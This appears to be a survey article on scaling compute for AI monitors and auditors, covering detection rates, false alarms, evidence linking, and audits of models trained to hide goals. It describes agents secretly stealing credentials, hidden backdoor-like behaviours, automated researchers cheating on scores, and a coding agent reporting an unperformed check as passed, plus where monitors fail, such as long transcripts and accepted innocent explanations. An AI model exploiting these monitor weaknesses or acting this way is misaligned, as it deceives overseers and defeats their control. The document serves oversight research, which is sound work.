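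### Reading the same run five times

Repeated readings can catch more misconduct. Suppose one reading catches 50% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If the monitor reads each run five times independently and one flag is enough, it catches 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of bad runs, but it also flags 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of good ones. Requiring two flags loses some of the extra catches but removes most of the false alarms.

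These figures change a great deal when the readings make the same errors. Suppose every reading misses the misconduct in the same 40% of bad runs and flags the same 0.5% of good runs. The remaining errors are independent, and a single reading has the same error rates as before. The table assumes that 1 run in 10,000 is bad.

| Objections needed | Independent: bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | False alarms per true one | Shared blind spots: bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | False alarms per true one |
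|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading only | 50% | 1% | 200 | 50% | 1% | 200 |
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 4.9% | 506 | 60% | 3.0% | 496 |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 0.1% | 12 | 60% | 0.5% | 88 |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 0.001% | 0.2 | 58% | 0.5% | 86 |

If the readings are independent, requiring two objections is better than relying on a single reading in every respect except the compute it takes. It still helps when some errors recur in every reading, but then no number of readings can catch more than 60% of bad runs or clear the good runs that always look suspicious. An imperfect checker limits the gains from repeated attempts at a task in much the same way.

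*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector that reads an agent's internal states at each call, and its flags cluster. If it flagged each call independently at its nominal 5% rate, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one flag, but only 59% did. These are successive calls rather than repeated readings of one call, though the arithmetic is the same. Using different monitors can reduce the overlap. In *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, the best group of three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical ones.

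### Four oversight jobs

"Monitoring" covers jobs with quite different limits, and only the review of long logs closely resembles investigating a network.

| Job | What usually limits it | Where extra inference compute might help |
|---|---|---|
| Live flagging | Delay, false alarms and missing context | A second look at flagged actions |
| Review of long logs | Finding scattered evidence and connecting it | Searches in new places, and checks of each finding |
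| Auditing a model for hidden problems | Thinking of the right test | More experiments of different kinds |
| Judging research or plans | No early, reliable sign of whether the work is good | Rerunning experiments and checking individual claims |

Live flagging has to be fast. The reasoning monitor in *The Agent Knew* took 33 seconds per call when it handled one call at a time. An agent that waited for it before each of 200 actions would spend almost two hours waiting. Longer reasoning adds to the delay, and it can't supply a fact the monitor never received, such as whether the user owns the files the agent is about to delete.

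A reviewer of long logs has more time but has to find what matters. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that doesn't use a language model and that groups related pieces of evidence and links them before the monitor starts. Across eight models, monitors using it were better at identifying important decisions and locating evidence in most settings. RepoGraph, another way of linking the code, mostly did worse than giving the monitor the original material, so the benefit depends on how the program organises the evidence.

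An auditor can question the model and try new inputs instead of relying on old records. If an input reliably produces bad behaviour, anyone can use it to reproduce that behaviour. Auditing is therefore more like hunting for software flaws than investigating logs, and extra compute may help more with auditing than with log investigation. But an auditor who finds nothing can't conclude the model is safe, because bad behaviour may appear only under conditions nobody tried.

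Judging research is harder to fit into the comparison. A judge can rerun an experiment to confirm a number, but that doesn't show whether the experiment measured the right thing. In an example from Sun and colleagues, dropping incomplete records from an analysis may be reasonable but still change which people the result describes. A judge evaluating a plan has to decide before seeing the outcome, and will never see it if the plan is rejected.

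### Spending on evidence

If missing evidence is often the limit, operators should invest in logs and tools as well as in reasoning. The best support for this comes from Anthropic's work with Apollo, which tested Anthropic's classifier with planted attacks. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how well the classifier would have done by reasoning for longer with the old information, so this isn't a direct comparison of evidence with compute.

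Logging more of an agent's activity doesn't necessarily slow it down. *AgentSpy* (2026) ran agents with and without tools that log their operating-system and network activity, and found no significant difference in running time. Storing and reading the extra records still takes resources.

Operators should keep records that a monitor can link together. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) recommends collecting records from varied sources that share stable identifiers, rather than simply collecting more logs. If an agent's tool log and the network log carry the same session number, a monitor can match a command to the connection it opened. The study also suggests using failed attempts to reconstruct an attack to identify missing records.

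Operators can also ask agents to make their work easier to check, for example by handing in the data, commands and tests behind each important claim so that the monitor can rerun them. Since planted changes passed every existing test, some of the monitor's compute should probably go into writing new tests. The rest is probably best used on cases flagged by a check that needs less compute, with several monitors that differ enough to make different mistakes.

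Finally, operators need many harmless runs to learn how often a monitor raises false alarms. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but this only shows that its false positive rate is probably below 0.4%. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad, there could still be about 50 false alarms for each true one. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

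An operator may have to repeat the measurement whenever the agent gets new tools. Another detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% when Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools it had learned.

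## What AI monitors and auditors gain from more compute

An operator can improve a monitor by letting it reason for longer, having it read each transcript several times, giving it better tools or evidence, or replacing the model. Longer reasoning and repeated readings are the only changes here that just add inference compute, and researchers have mostly studied the others.

### Spotting decisions worth checking

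AgentMonBench, an October 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests whether monitors can find consequential decisions in an agent's work and point to the evidence. It has three parts of 100 examples each. In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted about five requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor has to identify the missing rules that the code still follows. SilentSwap contains the planted code changes described earlier, five per project, and the monitor is told there are five. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something. The monitor sees the session up to the objection and has to name the decision the user most needed to confirm, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup.

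Sun and colleagues varied the model and whether monitors worked from the original material (the code or session) or from evidence organised by the researchers' linking program. The table shows scores from 0 to 1, averaged over eight models.

| Part | What the score measures | Original material | Organised evidence | Best model with organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
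| SpecGAP | Locating the code | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| SilentSwap | Understanding the change | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing the evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Organising the evidence helped monitors find it more than it helped them understand it. Even the best model named the right decision only about half the time in real sessions.

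In each round of SpecGAP and SilentSwap, the monitor searches, reads or finishes. In a small test with two models, Sun and colleagues varied the limit from four to eight rounds in SpecGAP and from four to six in SilentSwap. With organised evidence, the scores for identifying missing requirements and locating changed code moved by less than 0.03, and more rounds did not consistently raise them.

The largest limit is only double the smallest, so this result is weak evidence that monitors don't benefit from a larger budget. The projects are also small. The average input is about 23,000 tokens and a single read can return up to 65,000, so the monitor may already see most of what it needs in four rounds.

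FeedbackTrace gives the monitor the whole session in one query. The other two parts of AgentMonBench always use rounds, so the benchmark can't show whether a monitor does better by reading a log in full or by querying it.

Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three models to see where they began. In SpecGAP and SilentSwap, the monitor had the relevant code in view in 69% to 81% of the failed cases and still misjudged it. In APTInvestBench, where agents investigate intrusions, about three quarters of the losses came before the agents retrieved the evidence. The amount of material probably explains much of the difference. More searching can't do much for a monitor that misreads evidence it already has. Longer reasoning might help, but Sun and colleagues didn't vary reasoning length.

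Every example in the main test contains something to find, so a separate test measured false alarms. Three models reviewed 50 sessions that warranted a warning and 50 that did not. From the original sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the first group and 36% of the second. With organised evidence, GLM-5.3 caught slightly more (54%) and its false positive rate fell to 16%, but Luna's false positive rate was still 84%.

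Sun and colleagues also added a review step to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and compared its work on five research tasks with and without it. In one task, Codex ran a check of an outside service and reported that it had passed. With the review step, Codex found that the check had reused a stored response and never contacted the service, and told the user. The review changed the outcome in all five tasks. However, the researchers chose the tasks from known problems and ran each version once, and the review added instructions and tools as well as extra work. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the extra compute.

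### Longer transcripts

Monitors do worse when they have more to read. In the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions (median about 9,500 tokens), three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of sessions. In the longest third (median about 86,000 tokens), they did so in 42%. Organising the evidence raised the 42% figure by about 11 percentage points.

The long and short groups contain different sessions, so the long ones may also be harder for reasons other than length. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct result by Martin and Roger, who found that monitors become less accurate as the amount of harmless material around a dangerous action grows.

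This complicates measuring what a monitor gains from compute. A monitor uses more tokens on a long transcript because there is more to read. A chart of detection against tokens across different transcripts could slope downwards even if extra compute helped on every one of them, so researchers have to vary the compute on the same transcript.

### Reading again, or reading with hints

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested shortening the transcript before the final judgement. In the first stage, a model reads the full transcript and selects the suspicious steps. In the second, a model reads only those steps and gives a suspicion score.

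They then added hints, mostly from ordinary programs, that link steps touching the same file, mark commands that security scanners recognise, and flag actions that go beyond the user's task. For example, an agent may write a file early on, make it executable much later and run it later still. Each step looks harmless on its own, but a hint can show that they are connected.

The monitors were six inexpensive models. They read 1,037 transcripts in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did a system administration job while secretly carrying out an attack, such as stealing credentials. The researchers removed all of Opus's reasoning from the transcripts.

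Hints increased the share of attacks caught by five of the six models when the threshold was set so that a monitor flagged 5% of harmless transcripts. The weakest model gained the most, at 19 percentage points. The best monitor, Qwen3.6-Flash, still caught only 51.8% of attacks. This experiment varied the information given to the monitors, so it provides only indirect evidence about compute.

Smaller tests, on 200 attacks and 200 harmless transcripts, kept the hints but changed other parts of the method. The table shows the share of attacks caught at the same 5% false positive rate.

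| Setup | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading in the second stage | 18% | 51% | 43% |
| Three readings, averaged | 23% | 58% | 46% |
| Five readings, averaged | 22% | 60% | 49% |
| One reading, with a neutral warning about deception | 31% | 47% | 42% |
| One reading, with a sceptical warning about deception | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| One reading, with Qwen3.6-Flash in the second stage | 46% | 51% | not tested |

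The repeated readings are direct evidence about the effect of more inference compute. Five readings caught four to nine percentage points more attacks than one, and most of the gain came by the third or fourth. This is roughly what we would expect if the readings share many of their errors. The extra readings take fairly little compute because they repeat only the second stage, which reads only the selected steps.

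These gains are small compared with the noise in the test. With a 5% false positive rate on 200 harmless transcripts, about ten transcripts determine the threshold. When Ben-Levi and colleagues removed individual components of the hints, the share of attacks caught changed by −11 to +12 points. GPT-4.1-mini never did worse when a component was removed, which would be odd if the differences were reliable.

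Replacing the model in the second stage made a much larger difference. GPT-4.1-mini caught 18% of attacks with one reading and 22% with five. When Qwen3.6-Flash made the final judgement instead, detection rose to 46%. But Qwen ran at a high reasoning setting, while GPT-4.1-mini answers without a long reasoning phase, so the test can't separate the effect of inference compute from the effect of training.

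A short warning about how the agent might try to deceive the monitor takes almost no compute. A sceptical version of this warning raised GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate by 17 points, nearly three times the gain from five readings. The same warning made GPT-4.1-mini slightly worse, so an operator would have to test the wording on each model.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 classify 1,200 failures by monitors that had no hints. In about half, the monitor hadn't noticed the attack at all. Hints greatly reduced this kind of failure, and almost eliminated it in the stronger monitors. In most of the failures that remained, the monitor noticed the action but accepted an innocent explanation, or described the attack correctly but scored it too low. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest training monitors specifically to score transcripts correctly when they have all the evidence. A model that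 rereads a transcript may repeat its misjudgement.

### A budget curve for monitors

No study appears to have plotted a monitor's detection rate against tokens or dollars over a range comparable to the one AISI used for attacks. The five readings and AgentMonBench's limits on rounds come closest, but neither varied how long a monitor reasons. Anthropic's two-stage classifier for coding agents allows a comparison between a quick verdict and a reasoned one, but the reasoning stage received only the actions the quick filter had flagged.

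Such a curve would need a fixed false positive rate at every budget, because a monitor can always catch more misconduct by flagging more transcripts. For each budget, it would also have to use the verdict the monitor would give if it stopped there. Unlike an attacking agent's curve, a monitor's curve could fall, because further reasoning can lead a monitor to drop a correct suspicion.

Cost may be one reason nobody has done this. Confirming a very low false positive rate takes about 30,000 harmless transcripts. If each is 100,000 tokens long, reading them all once takes three billion tokens, and each larger budget on the curve requires a multiple of that. Researchers could start with a false positive rate of 1% or 5%, which takes far fewer transcripts to confirm but is too high for an operator looking for rare misconduct.

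### Pooling many audits

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that investigates a model trained to hide a goal. The agent can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic had earlier given human teams the same challenge, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

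The agent found it in 13% of runs when working alone, and often stuck with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, the success rate rose to 42%. This is the clearest evidence that auditors benefit from more compute, although the outer loop also changed the method.

The gain could probably have been larger. All the investigations had the same target, so if each independently has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. If "many" means ten or more, the findings often included the right answer but the outer loop failed to pick it out. Better judgement in the outer loop might then help more than further investigations.

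Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same challenge, so the 42% figure may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. The agent also had trouble keeping track of its work over a long investigation. This is a reason to run several separate investigations rather than one long one, but Anthropic's results don't compare the two with equal compute.

Agents did much better when told what to look for. Anthropic's second agent receives a description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours.

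A third agent searches for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten behaviours researchers had planted, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. The extra compute therefore created more work for people, as it did when an agent searched AISI's source code for flaws.

### Tools that the agent doesn't use

AuditBench tests whether tools that produce useful evidence also help an agent that has to decide how to use them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One version withholds criticism only from researchers at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

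The auditing agent, which uses Claude Haiku 4.5, writes 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. They kept its token budget fixed, so AuditBench doesn't show how its success rate changes with the budget either.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
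|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three special prompting tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and automatic batches: dictating the start of a reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and automatic batches: writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automatic batches: continuing plain text | 58.0% |

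The three special prompting tools use the same techniques as the automatic batches. One makes the model begin its reply with words the agent chooses, another has it write a message as if it were the user, and the third has it continue plain text. These techniques can reveal things the model was trained to hide in ordinary conversation.

But when the agent had to write each prompt itself, the tools added nothing. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when agents did use a helpful tool, they often called it only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. The automatic versions did much better because another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the replies.

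That improvement comes partly from compute. A batch of 100 replies can contain up to 12,800 tokens, about half as many as the agent writes in a whole run, and these don't count toward the 25,000-token limit. Writing the prompts takes further tokens. The automatic tools therefore use compute that the agent would otherwise have left unused, as agents did on several tasks discussed earlier. To separate the effects, researchers could give every agent the same number of replies from the target model and vary only who writes the prompts.

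The model that praises Anthropic researchers shows why varied prompts matter. It behaves normally with everyone else, so a long conversation won't reveal the behaviour unless the agent claims to work at Anthropic. The agent rarely found the behaviour through ordinary chat. When it used automatic batches of user messages, the model began writing some from people who said they worked there. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

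Additional evidence can also distract an agent. Petri had already held long conversations with each model, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. They found one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, more often (in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but found another, a strong concern for animal welfare, less often (in 37 runs, compared with 60). Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about sabotage, and many agents looked for sabotage.

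Some agents had the right evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues think that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with coming up with the right one. If so, additional compute should help most when agents use it to generate different hypotheses and then check several of them.

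Even the best tools barely helped on the hardest models. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Automatic text continuation found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent do worse. It is unclear which group is more like a future model with a problem that nobody planted.

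A person working with an auditing agent may do better, at least at catching overt sabotage. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without concealing it. The person and the agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the study didn't compare different amounts of compute.

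### Research with and without a score

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, described earlier, had a goal that suits a long search because they received a score after every attempt. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) measures success by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score the agent's method closed. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten forms of misbehaviour.

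On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and one run made more than 150 attempts. Methods proposed by six experienced researchers closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, so the comparison partly measures the value of feedback.

The approach also worked on a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method closed 65% of the gap, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72%.

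An agent that can see its score may also cheat to improve it. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from the project, and it found attempted cheating in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's misconduct still tends to show in its written reasoning. Without an independent count, nobody can know how many attempts the monitor missed or whether a second reading would have found more.

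AI models are much worse at judging research that has no score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for Fable 5's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance.

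These results leave open whether extra compute would help models judge proposals. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that Fable 5 seemed to use very few tokens and couldn't search the web, and estimated that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model agrees more with the researchers when it reasons for longer or looks up earlier work.

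Baig and colleagues describe evaluations of research ideas as hard to verify, and they use researchers' preferences as the standard. They improved agreement by having the researchers discuss their differences and by keeping only labels the researchers felt strongly about. A higher score would therefore mean that a model shares more of the researchers' confident opinions, which could be wrong about which project would succeed.

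A model with a large compute budget could instead gather new evidence about the proposals by running a small version of each experiment before choosing between them. A quick experiment can show whether a method works on a small model, but it can't settle whether the project addresses an important risk.
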